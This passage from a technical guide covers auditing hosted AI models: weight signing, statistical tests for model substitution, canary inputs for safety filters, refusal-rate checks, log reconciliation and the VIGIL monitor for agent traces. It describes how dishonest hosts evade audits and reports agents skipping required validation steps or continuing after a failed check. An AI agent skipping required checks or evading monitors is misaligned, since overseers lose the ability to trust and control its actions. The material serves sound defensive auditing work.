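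Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* extends the idea to model files. Its tool adds a small verification program to the workload, and the model server starts only if verification succeeds. Sigstore described the tool as an alpha version. It checks only workloads that have a particular label at creation, so anyone who can create a workload without the label can avoid the check. The host therefore also needs a rule that rejects unlabelled workloads.

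### Changes after the check

CoSAI describes a signature as a guarantee for the period between signing and verification. It recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends verifying again just before loading the files from disk into memory.

Once the weights are in memory, someone can change the copy used to answer requests without altering the files on disk, so hashing the files again would not detect the change. Hashing the memory is difficult because serving software splits the weights across several chips and may rearrange them for speed. The bytes in memory may therefore not match those in the files, even if nobody has tampered with them.

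A check also fails if the person who can change the model can change the checker. An administrator with access to both could load different weights and replace the approved hash, or make the verification program always report success. Su and colleagues assume that the running system's hashes are genuine and do not test an attacker who forges them. Keeping the signing key and the admission rules under a separate team protects a host against one dishonest administrator or one stolen account, but it does not protect the shop against the host itself, which employs both teams. The shop would need evidence from a source the host cannot alter, which hardware measurements are meant to provide.

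Errors in the record itself pass every later check. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) covers systems in which one AI agent signs a list of requirements and passes it to others. In one test, the researchers tampered with the lists before they were signed, and all 129 signatures still verified. Similarly, the shop's manager might sign a record with a refund limit of £500 instead of £50. Someone other than the record's author should compare the record with the intended policy before anyone signs it.

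### Allowing for honest differences

Honest hosts differ in their chips, software and default settings, so the record has to describe a set of acceptable configurations, which is the set R(t) in the definition of authorised service. Listing whole configurations is safer than listing options for each field, because separate options also permit combinations the host hasn't tested. For example, two chip types, two cache precisions and two software versions make eight combinations, and the host may have tested only three of them.

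Leaving out a legitimate configuration causes false alarms. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) developed a test for partial substitution and calibrated it on 16 to 19 configurations at a time. Some of these included penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself, because they had found that one developer's own endpoint applied such a penalty. In simulated audits with short answers, the test flagged that endpoint 26.9% of the time without those configurations and 3.5% of the time with them.

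Accepting too wide a set of configurations hides real deviations. Karvonen and colleagues accepted two generations of NVIDIA chips, the A100 and the H200, as honest hardware for one model. Differences between the chips made it harder to detect a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Detection improved when the provider and the verifier both used H200s. A customer who needs to catch small deviations therefore has a reason to insist on one type of chip.

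Only the customer can decide which differences are acceptable. Mei and colleagues included 4-bit copies in their set, so their test treats them as legitimate, while Cai and colleagues count undeclared quantisation as substitution. The provider of another endpoint documented that it added its own system prompt, and the test flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. If the shop has agreed to that prompt, it belongs in the set and the auditor should recalibrate the test. The alarm is correct if the shop bought the model on the understanding that nobody would add instructions.

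### Closed models

A customer of a closed model such as Claude knows the model's name but has no weight files to hash, so only the developer can establish which weights belong to that name.

Developers differ in whether a new release gets a new name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind a model ID never change and that an updated version gets a new ID. This applies even to IDs without a date, such as "claude-sonnet-4-6". For some older models, Anthropic also accepts short aliases that point to the latest dated version, so a reference record should use the full ID. DeepSeek (2026) kept the existing model name when it launched the general release of V4 Pro in August. A record containing only that name could not distinguish the general release from whatever the name referred to before.

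Even a fixed model ID covers only part of the pipeline. Anthropic notes that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the ID stays the same, and that these changes occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. A customer who needs a particular safety classifier to stay in place has to get a separate commitment to that.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, an API customer can list up to three fallback models to try in turn when Claude Fable 5 declines a request. The shop can copy this list into its reference record. The response contains a marker wherever a switch occurred, but Anthropic warns that later turns in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model without a marker. A shop that counts only the markers will undercount the answers from the fallback model. It should log both the model it requested and the model named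 in each response. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), logs both.

These labels help an honest developer's customers notice disclosed changes, but they are weak evidence against a dishonest host or relay, which can write any name in the field. If the developer signed the model name together with the request and the answer, a relay could not alter the name undetected, and the customer would have a signed statement to hold the developer to if the name proved false.

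A developer could also publish a hash of the weights for each model ID without releasing the weights. An auditor with access to the developer's files could later check the stored weights against the hash. The customer would still need evidence that the hashed weights produced a particular answer.

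## Testing the model through its answers

A customer with no access to the host's machines can still test the model by sending requests and studying the answers. The tests differ mainly in what they require. Some need only the text of the answers, while others also need trusted answers for comparison, a copy of the weights, or the token probabilities that some hosts return.

### Asking the model and classifying its text

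The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked four open-weight models and their 8-bit copies such questions 500 times each. The answers contained only the model family and developer, such as "Gemma" and "Google DeepMind". Fewer than 5% of answers to questions about size or precision were right, and many were refusals or made up. A correct answer of "Llama" would therefore not reveal that a 70-billion-parameter Llama had been sold as the 405-billion version. The family name is weak evidence too, because a system prompt can give a model a different name.

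An auditor can collect thousands of answers from each candidate model and train a smaller model, called a text classifier, to tell them apart by style. Cai and colleagues tried four kinds of classifier on quantised copies, training them on 10,000 answers from each version, but accuracy was about the same as chance. Earlier classifiers had distinguished larger and smaller models of one series with around 80% accuracy, so the method has some use for detecting substitution with a smaller model from the same series.

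Benchmark scores are also poor at revealing lower precision. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% at 8 bits. An auditor who doesn't know the host's temperature setting can't tell whether a slightly low score comes from the model or from that setting.

### Comparing two sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat detecting model substitution as a standard statistical problem. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted reference, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be a local copy of published weights, or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

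Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let y and y′ be two reference answers to a prompt, and z and z′ two answers from the endpoint. Let k(a, b) be the number of positions at which answers a and b have the same token. Then

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

where E is the average over pairs. Suppose two reference answers agree in 12 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint answers in 13, and one of each in only 9. The MMD is 12 + 13 − 18 = 7. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

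To judge whether an MMD of 7 is large, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give an MMD of at least 7, the test flags the endpoint.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a host adds to text to recognise it later. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Hosts often return text without showing where each token ends, so the auditor has to compare characters instead, which is harder. Even so, in the simulations the test detected every swap between unrelated models, and 75% of swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1. An audit cost less than a dollar.

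Cai and colleagues later found the test less effective. Its power was below 20% against 8-bit copies of smaller models, even when every answer came from the copy. For larger models, power fell to about 5%, the false-alarm rate, when only a fifth of the answers came from the copy. Neither study explains why their results differ, but an auditor should not rely on this test to find 8-bit copies.

A large distance does not by itself mean a different model, because the test also detects differences unrelated to the weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints. In that study, answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Perplexity's answers looked less varied than the reference answers, which a different sampling set-up could explain.

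An agent's choice of tool may matter more than its wording. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to that choice. It counts two samples as matching only if they come from the same prompt template and the model picked the same option, so the statistic reduces to the squared distance between two lists of frequencies. Suppose a customer complains about a broken kettle, and the shop's declared model issues a refund 70% of the time, asks for a photo 20% of the time and calls a manager 10% of the time. If the endpoint's figures are 50%, 40% and 10%, the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0² = 0.08. With enough samples, any difference in these frequencies becomes detectable.

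### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Developers of closed models don't publish the weights, so the only trusted reference is their own endpoint. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) describes a test for this case that uses facts a model only just knows. Most models agree on common facts, and a model may give a different answer each time when asked about very obscure ones. On some questions in between, one model keeps giving the same answer and other models often give a different one. The repeated answer can be wrong, because the test only checks whether answers match those from the reference endpoint.

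The auditor asks the reference model to propose questions about obscure facts with numerical answers, such as dates or quantities. The auditor then asks it each question again with different prompts and settings, and keeps the questions whose answer stays the same. In trials with four models, the reference model repeated its stored answers 84% to 93% of the time, and other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time.

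Next, the auditor measures how often the reference disagrees with itself. Suppose it gives a different answer on 5 of 300 questions. The observed rate is 1.7%, but the true rate could be higher, so the test uses the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, about 4.3%. Call this p₀. The auditor then sends the questions to the relay and counts the mismatches, k. The test flags the relay if

P(X ≥ k) < 0.05, where X follows a binomial distribution with n = 300 and probability p₀

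With these numbers, it takes 20 mismatches to raise an alarm.

Fang and colleagues tried the test on 16 models, replacing each with every other model in the same or a cheaper price tier. It flagged all 155 substitutions and none of the 16 endpoints that served the correct model. A later run on more models gave no false alarms in 28 trials, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding question preparation.

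Honest relays often add a system prompt or change the temperature, and Fang and colleagues also tested whether this causes false alarms. Across 30 honest set-ups with such changes, their test raised none, while model equality testing flagged 29. Those flags were correct by that test's own definition, because it assumes identical settings and the output distributions did differ, but they would be useless to a customer who had agreed to the changes.

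Wu and colleagues based their study of 20 relays on the same idea, but they measured accuracy instead of agreement with stored answers. A gap in accuracy is easier to explain to a customer than a mismatch in wrong answers, although it does not identify the model that answered.

### Watching one endpoint for changes

A customer who has already tested an endpoint may only want to know whether it has changed since. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects changes using "border inputs", which are prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost tied for the top score.

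These prompts are so sensitive because of how logits are converted into probabilities. If the logits of the two leading tokens differ by d, the first token has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)) at temperature T. When d is zero, each token has a 50% chance. If a small change to the weights raises d to 0.02, the first token's probability rises to only 50.5% at temperature 1, but to 88% at temperature 0.01. Chauvin and colleagues prove that when two tokens are exactly tied, almost any small change in the weights becomes easier and easier to detect as the temperature approaches zero. If one token has a clear lead, the same change becomes nearly impossible to detect, because the model picks that token every time.

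An auditor can find border inputs without knowing anything about the model. The auditor sends many random short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the endpoint allows, and keeps those whose answers did not all begin with the same token. For most of the commercial endpoints tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor records how often each first token appears and repeats the measurement later. If a prompt that used to give two tokens about equally often now gives only one of them, something has changed. Most of the 131 endpoints tested had usable border inputs. Monitoring cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that needs only text.

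The test detects change since a baseline but cannot establish which model is running. If a relay was already using a substitute when the customer took the baseline, the substitute will pass every later check. A Prime Intellect customer who took a baseline before the break-in would probably have got an alarm if their requests reached the affected deployment. DeepSeek's announced October update would probably have set off the same alarm, and a harmless change of chips could also do so.

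The endpoint also has to apply the temperature setting. *API-TAIL* checked 36 endpoints on OpenRouter and found 6 that appeared not to apply it.

### Ranking answers with a local copy of the model

An auditor who can run the declared model locally can compare each of the endpoint's answers with a sample of the model's own. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the endpoint once and to their own copy 100 times, then check where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100.

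The test orders answers by score. At every position in an answer, the local copy ranks all possible next tokens by probability. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so an answer full of unlikely tokens gets a high score. In the refund example, "approved" is the top token and contributes log 1 = 0, while "late" is third and contributes log 3 ≈ 1.1.

If the endpoint runs the declared model with the declared settings, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local ones. Let r be the share of local answers with a lower score, with ties broken at random. Over many prompts, the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

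ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value of r. Each term compares an observed value with the place it would have in a perfectly even spread.

Zhu and colleagues report power averaged over every share of substituted answers, from none to all. This average ranged from 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit copies of three small models, and from 0.05 to 0.13 against 8-bit copies. A test that flags at random would score 0.05. Against hidden system prompts designed to make the model comply with harmful requests, the average was at least 0.86. This is useful for safety because a hash of the weights would not reveal such a prompt.

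The rank-based test is also less sensitive to formatting than model equality testing. One host of a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character, and model equality testing flagged the endpoint in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, it flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials. The rank-based test flagged the same endpoint in 19% of trials without the correction.

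Both tests check whether the answers, taken together, are plausible for the declared model. An auditor who also knows the random seed can try to reproduce each answer token by token, as Karvonen and colleagues do.

### Looking for a few odd answers

If a host sends only one request in ten to a cheaper model, the average over all the answers barely changes, and honest hosts already differ from one another by more than that. *API-TAIL*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish partial substitution from a changed setting. A changed setting shifts all the answers a little, while partial substitution makes a few of them very unusual.

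The test starts by measuring how surprising each answer is to a local copy of the declared model. The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the copy gives it. In the refund example at temperature 1, the surprisal is 0.35 for "approved", 1.35 for "pending" and 3.35 for "late". The model's average surprisal at that position, weighted by probability, is 0.71. Choosing "late" therefore adds an excess of 2.64, and choosing "approved" subtracts 0.36. The test adds up the excess over the whole answer and divides by the spread that chance alone would produce:

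z(T) = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprisal of the token at position t, H_t is its expected value, σ_t² is its variance, and T is the temperature used in the calculation. Answers that the declared model generated at that temperature should have z values scattered around zero. If every position resembled the one in the refund example, a 30-token answer would reach z = 3 when its total surprisal exceeded the expected total by about 11.

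The next step is temperature alignment, because the auditor may not know the host's temperature. Calculating z at the wrong temperature makes every honest answer look too surprising or not surprising enough. The test therefore calculates z at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the z values of all the answers add up to nearly zero. This corrects for most of the effect of an unusual setting, while a substitute's answers tend to stay atypical whatever temperature the auditor assumes. When the researchers fixed the temperature at 1, power dropped to zero in three of their four main comparisons.

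The test then counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the declared model locally in each configuration they considered legitimate and simulated thousands of honest audits. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of honest audits did not exceed, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold for all configurations. The threshold was five to eight answers out of 200, depending on the model and answer length.

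The audit's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The researchers simulated substitution by mixing in answers from other models. When 10% of answers were substituted, an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

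The results for Qwen3.8-27B show where the test fails. The short answers had at most 30 tokens and the long ones up to 400:

| Substitute for 10% of requests | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |

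Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of the same model, so it is a natural substitute for a host that still has old servers running. Its long answers almost never triggered the test when they came from the developer's own platform. Power stayed at or below 7% even when the researchers substituted a quarter of the requests or doubled the number of requests to 400. The same release was much easier to catch when it came from another host, so how a host runs the substitute can matter as much as which model it is.

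The test is designed to accept low-precision copies of the model, so a pass also reveals little about precision. On long answers, however, it still flagged one Gemma endpoint with 4-bit weights in 13.5% of audits.

The company also ran the rank-based test and model equality testing on short answers, with thresholds set on the same range of legitimate configurations. Both had zero power to detect 10% substitution with each model's main substitute. This is probably because neither has a step like temperature alignment, so a threshold high enough to pass every legitimate configuration also passes a host that substitutes a little. The company adapted both tests itself, and its main version of model equality testing used only two answers per prompt. A separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt, as in the original design, also gave zero power, even at 25% substitution. The earlier results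 for these tests came from comparisons with a single known configuration, so these findings do not contradict them.

### How power depends on the share of substituted requests

An auditor can test for model substitution by counting atypical answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of the authorised model's answers are atypical, compared with 25% of a substitute model's. The auditor sends 200 requests and flags the endpoint if more than three answers are atypical.

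An honest endpoint produces one atypical answer on average (200 × 0.005). The binomial distribution gives a 1.9% chance of more than three, which is the false-alarm rate. Now suppose each request has a 10% chance of going to the substitute, so that about 20 of the 200 do. The chance that any one answer is atypical becomes

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0295

The auditor can expect 5.9 atypical answers, and the chance of more than three is 84%. The same calculation for other shares gives:

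| Share of requests substituted | Expected atypical answers in 200 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| 5% | 3.5 | 45% |
| 10% | 5.9 | 84% |
| 25% | 13.3 | 99.9% |

At 5% substitution, the auditor is more likely to miss the substitution than to detect it. Sending 400 requests and raising an alarm when more than five answers are atypical raises the detection rate to 69%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. More requests help much less if the substitute closely resembles the declared model. If 5% of the substitute's answers were atypical instead of 25%, an audit of 200 requests would detect 10% substitution only 12% of the time.

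After an alarm, the customer may want to know how many requests were affected. Fang and colleagues estimate this from the mismatches on their knowledge questions:

share ≈ (relay's mismatch rate − reference's mismatch rate) / (substitute's mismatch rate − reference's mismatch rate)

If the reference disagrees with its stored answers 5% of the time, the substitute 45% and the relay 13%, the estimated share of requests going to the substitute is (13 − 5)/(45 − 5), or 20%. The auditor has to guess which model the substitute is, and can repeat the calculation for several candidates to get a range. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates the share from text, using prompts that ask the model to produce something at random. Its method first sends a small pilot batch to predict how many requests the full audit will need.

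### Token probabilities

Some hosts return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These carry far more information than the chosen token alone. If the probability of "approved" drops from 70.5% to 69%, an auditor who sees only text would need thousands of answers to notice, but one who sees log-probabilities can observe the change directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

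Researchers disagree about how far to trust log-probability analysis. In the first version of their paper, Cai and colleagues wrote that it "offers stronger guarantees when available". The abstract of a later version describes these methods as "defeated by inherent inference nondeterminism", and software-only methods in general as "fundamentally unreliable". Cai and colleagues had already reported in the first version that the same model gave different log-probabilities on different chips and with different serving software. Even at temperature zero, the text from commercial endpoints never exactly matched the text from the researchers' own copies across 100 prompts.

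Chauvin and colleagues deal with this noise by averaging. They send a prompt consisting of the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the leading candidates. They do this ten times for each of the two endpoints, or for one endpoint at two different dates. The statistic is the average gap between the two sets:

S = (1/m) Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|

where m is the number of different tokens that appeared, and ā_i and b̄_i are the average log-probabilities of token i in each set. Shuffling the measurements between the sets shows how large S can get by chance, as in model equality testing.

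The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models, some with only tiny changes. They scored each test by its AUC, which is roughly the chance that the test gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5. The log-probability test scored 0.915 and model equality testing scored 0.670. The log-probability test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Using it to check an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

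These results show that some log-probability methods work despite noise, so the later abstract is too sweeping if it covers detecting changes. It is more persuasive about identifying which model is running. The noise in the benchmark came from other requests the server was handling at the same time. An auditor who compares a host with a local copy also faces differences in chips and software, and the test responds to any systematic difference. Averaging removes random fluctuations but not a constant offset between two kinds of chip. The method is therefore best suited to detecting when an endpoint changed, after which the auditor can use a slower test to find out what it changed to.

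### Hosts that try to pass

All of these tests assume that the host treats audit requests like ordinary traffic. A dishonest host may recognise audit requests and use the declared model only for those. It can also mix answers from the declared model with answers from a substitute, which weakens every test that relies on counting or averaging. Weaker models can imitate a stronger model's fingerprint, according to research that Wu and colleagues cite.

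A pass is better evidence against an accident than against fraud, because a routing fault or a bad software update affects audit requests the same way as other requests. An auditor can still miss the problem if all the audit requests go to one healthy server.

Audits are harder to recognise when they resemble normal use. The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* use ordinary prompts and send each one once, whereas model equality testing repeats its prompts. Fang and colleagues generate fresh questions for each audit target, and found that their test still worked when they reworded the questions or sent them one at a time. They offer no guarantee against a relay that recognises the questions anyway. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a host that knows exactly how it works.

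## Testing whether safety checks are active

A host can run the declared model and still leave a filter switched off. Anyone with ordinary access to the service can test for this by sending an input that the filter must block. An operator with access to the logs can also count the filter's verdicts, or check that an agent completed each required step before the action that step protects.

### Inputs that a check must block

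A good test input is harmless but falls under a rule that the declared check enforces. If the shop's input filter has a list of forbidden words, the shop can add an invented word, "zorvalith", and have its application send the question "What does zorvalith mean?" every hour. The model alone would answer the question, so a block must have come from the filter. A block confirms only that the word list is active. The filter for violent content and the refund check each need their own test input. For the refund check, the shop can request £51 on a dummy order, provided the payment system recognises the order as a test and moves no money if the check fails.

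The tester also has to see which check acted. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three kinds of refusal. When a classifier stops an answer, the response has the stop reason "refusal"; when an input fails validation, the service returns a 400 error; and when the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. A tester who treats all three as "blocked" will not notice that the classifier is off if the model refuses anyway. For Azure, Microsoft advises developers to check the finish reason, which shows whether the filter stopped the answer, and to confirm that the filter result contains no error.

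In 2025, Anthropic published a harmless string that triggered a refusal, so that developers could test how their applications responded. Nick Frichette reports on the security site Hacking the Cloud that the string no longer works, and that it gave attackers a predictable way to cause a failure. A test word that developers invent themselves and keep private carries less of that risk.

Test inputs have to take the same route as real traffic, using the same application, relay, credential and region. Sending text straight to the filter shows only that the filter works, because real requests might never reach it. On Amazon's Bedrock service, a caller can mark part of an input for checking and leave the rest unchecked, as AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains. If the test word is inside the marked part and the customer's message is outside it, the test will pass while real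 messages go unchecked.

A filter with a weakened threshold can also pass the test. Suppose a filter scores text from 0 to 1 and should block anything above 0.5, and the shop's two test inputs score 0.3 and 0.9. If someone raises the threshold to 0.8, the filter still allows the first input and blocks the second, but it now also allows text that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Test inputs that score just above and just below the declared threshold would catch this, though an update to the filter can shift their scores and cause a false alarm.

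A dishonest host could also run the filter only on test inputs it recognises, and a fixed test word is easy to spot after a few uses.

### How many refusals to expect

Some safety behaviour belongs to the model itself, and testing it takes requests that the model should refuse. The break-in at Prime Intellect provides realistic refusal rates for a calculation. Suppose a customer draws five requests at random from a set like JailbreakBench every hour and raises an alarm if the model refuses fewer than two. If the model refuses each request with probability r, then

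P(alarm) = (1 − r)⁵ + 5r(1 − r)⁴

The first term is the chance of no refusals, and the second is the chance of exactly one.

The chance of a false alarm is 0.00000079 at the original model's refusal rate on JailbreakBench (r = 0.98), so an hourly test would give one about every 145 years. The chance of an alarm at the substitute's refusal rate (r = 0.01) is 99.9%.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on which requests are used. The original model refused only 82.5% of the HarmBench requests, so the same rule applied to those requests would give a false alarm about once in 250 tests, or every ten days. The 98% figure is also uncertain because it was estimated from 100 requests. The true refusal rate could be 93%, in which case the rule would give a false alarm about once in 9,000 tests.

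The calculation assumes that the five results are independent. Results from five rewordings of one request would not be, because a model that answers one version will probably answer the others. Drawing the requests at random from a large and varied set avoids most of this problem.

It also assumes that every test request reaches the altered model. At Prime Intellect, unaltered deployments behind the same endpoint may have handled some of the traffic. If a share q of requests goes to the altered deployment, the overall refusal rate is

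r = 0.98(1 − q) + 0.01q

The table gives the chance of an alarm for several values of q. It also includes a larger test, which sends 100 requests and raises an alarm if the model refuses fewer than 90.

| Share of requests reaching the altered deployment | Alarm with 5 requests | Alarm with 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00008% | 0.0006% |
| 10% | 0.08% | 63% |
| 25% | 1.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 19% | Over 99.9% |
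| 100% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Five requests are enough to catch a complete replacement but will usually miss a partial one. Pooling the results of 20 hourly tests gives a customer the power of the larger test without sending more requests, but takes most of a day.

These figures assume that the host routes each request at random. With sticky routing, like Anthropic's in August 2025, sending more tests from one account may not help, but spreading them over several accounts is more likely to reach the altered deployment.

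### Comparing counts between stages

In a pipeline with an input filter and an output filter, every model call should have one input verdict and one output verdict. A message that the input filter blocks before it reaches the model has an input verdict but no model call, so the operator should compare model calls only with the input verdicts that allowed a message through.

Suppose the shop's application logs 100,000 model calls in a week, and the output filter's log contains 99,200 verdicts. The missing 800 are 0.8% of the calls, but the totals do not explain the gap. The shop matches the two logs by request number and sorts the 800 calls into four groups, with invented figures:

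| Explanation | Calls | Evidence in the logs | Did an unchecked answer go out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter timed out | 430 | A timeout error where the verdict should be | Only if the filter failed open |
| The application retried the call | 210 | Two calls with one request number, and a verdict on the second only | No, because the application discarded the first answer |
| A cache supplied the answer | 90 | No new call at the host, but an earlier verdict on the same answer | No, unless the filter's settings have changed since |
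| The call took an unguarded route | 70 | A credential that appears in no filtered call | Yes |

The shop's reference record requires the output filter to fail closed, so the 430 timeouts should have ended in error messages. The shop can confirm this by checking that no customer received an answer to those requests. The remaining 70 calls skipped the filter, and might come from a program that summarises orders for staff and calls the model directly.

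Test inputs would probably not have found those 70 calls. They are 0.07% of the total, so even if the gap affected requests at random, 100 test inputs would have a 93% chance of missing it. In practice the shop's tests go through its customer-service application, so they would never take the other program's route.

The number of verdicts can equal the number of calls even when some calls have no verdict. If the filter sometimes records two verdicts for one call, 800 duplicates would cancel out 800 missing verdicts. Matching verdicts to calls by request number avoids this problem, provided the logs are complete and genuine.

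Bedrock publishes many of the necessary counts. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists guardrail invocations separately for inputs and outputs and for each version of a guardrail. It also lists errors and interventions (cases where the guardrail acted on the content). According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics*, the counts of model calls include only successful requests. Requests that Bedrock rejects because of heavy traffic appear in neither the call count nor the error count. An operator who compares requests sent with calls counted could therefore find a gap even though every check ran.

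Bedrock has a second endpoint, bedrock-mantle, with its own metrics, so an operator who looks only at the first endpoint's count will miss any program that uses the second. Bedrock also counts failed deliveries of log entries. Operators should look at that number before making the comparison, because a lost entry can look like a skipped check.

The counts will also match if someone switches a gateway to a mode like agentgateway's "audit", which lets flagged content through. The shop should therefore also count the flagged answers its customers received, and that number should be zero.

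A drop in the number of answers the filter blocks can help reveal a weakened threshold. If the filter normally blocks 400 of 100,000 answers but one week blocks only 40, either the traffic or the filter has changed. Comparing the filter's current settings with the reference record should show which.

### Checking the order of an agent's steps

Counting works well when every call needs the same checks, but an agent's instructions may require a check only before a certain action or on a certain file. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor for such rules. It examines an agent's trace, the ordered record of its tool calls, and can block a call if a required step is missing.

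The main example is a recorded run in which an agent processed dashcam video for a self-driving car. The camera moves with the car, so the agent first estimated the camera's motion, then used the estimate to pick out other moving objects. Its instructions required it to validate the estimate before using it. The agent skipped that step and validated only the format of the final result, which passed. No individual tool call looked wrong, but an error in the estimate could make the car's planning software treat a pedestrian as part of the background.

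Li and colleagues write the broken rule as

□(reqVal(x) ∧ consume(x) ⇒ ◇⁻ valid(x))

The symbol □ means "always" and ◇⁻ means "at some earlier point". Whenever the agent uses an item x that requires validation, it must have validated x earlier. Because x is the same throughout, validating a different item does not count. In the shop, a refund check on order 4417 would not cover a refund on order 4418.

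VIGIL pauses the agent before a tool call takes effect and converts the trace into a list of events. Each event has an action, named arguments, an output, and a status showing whether it succeeded. A language model translates the agent's written instructions into formal rules, using only the actions and arguments that appear in the trace. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then tests each rule against the events. If the events contradict a rule, VIGIL blocks the call and identifies the event that broke the rule. The operator can then stop the run, ask a person to approve the call, or restore an earlier state and let the agent try again.

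The language model drafts the rules but has no part in judging the run. Some rules can't be judged until the run ends. For example, if the agent must notify a manager after a refund, the rule stays undecided while the agent still has time to do so.

The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. They compared it with two monitors that judge one tool call at a time, AgentSpec and Progent, and with Claude Opus 4.6 reading the whole trace:

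| Monitor | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL was only slightly better than the best alternative. Its advantage is mostly in detecting violations of rules that connect several steps.

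The false alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where violations are probably much rarer than in this test. If 1% of 10,000 runs broke a rule, the same error rates would produce about 96 correct alarms and 990 false ones. The researchers also excluded runs with ambiguous instructions or too little evidence in the trace, which an operator would have to deal with.

The errors had two main causes. In one missed violation, the agent ran a script that created an archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the rule required an integrity check in between. Both actions happened inside the script, so the trace contained only one call. In one false alarm, the instructions restricted "bulk" calendar changes, but the language model left out the word "bulk" when it drafted the rule. VIGIL then flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. A person reviewing the drafted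 rules before use could catch such mistakes.

Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills, which are packages of instructions and tools for agents. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of which the researchers confirmed as violations. They did not test live systems, because they had replaced outside programs with stand-ins that only logged each call. One Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a command-line program was missing or older than version 0.292.0. The agent ran the version check, got a result that did not meet the requirement, and continued anyway. Counting version checks would have missed this violation because the check did run, so the rule has to require a successful check before the first command.

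Other violations came from the instructions themselves. One NVIDIA skill did not limit retries, so the agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per trace, including 4.05 seconds to draft the rules. An operator could save reviewed rules and reuse them, which would cut the average to about a third of a second.

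The method depends on a complete and accurate trace. If the validation happened but its log entry is missing, VIGIL will report a skipped check. It also can't flag an action that never appears in the trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found little reporting of traces protected against tampering.

### Enforcing checks and watching for changes

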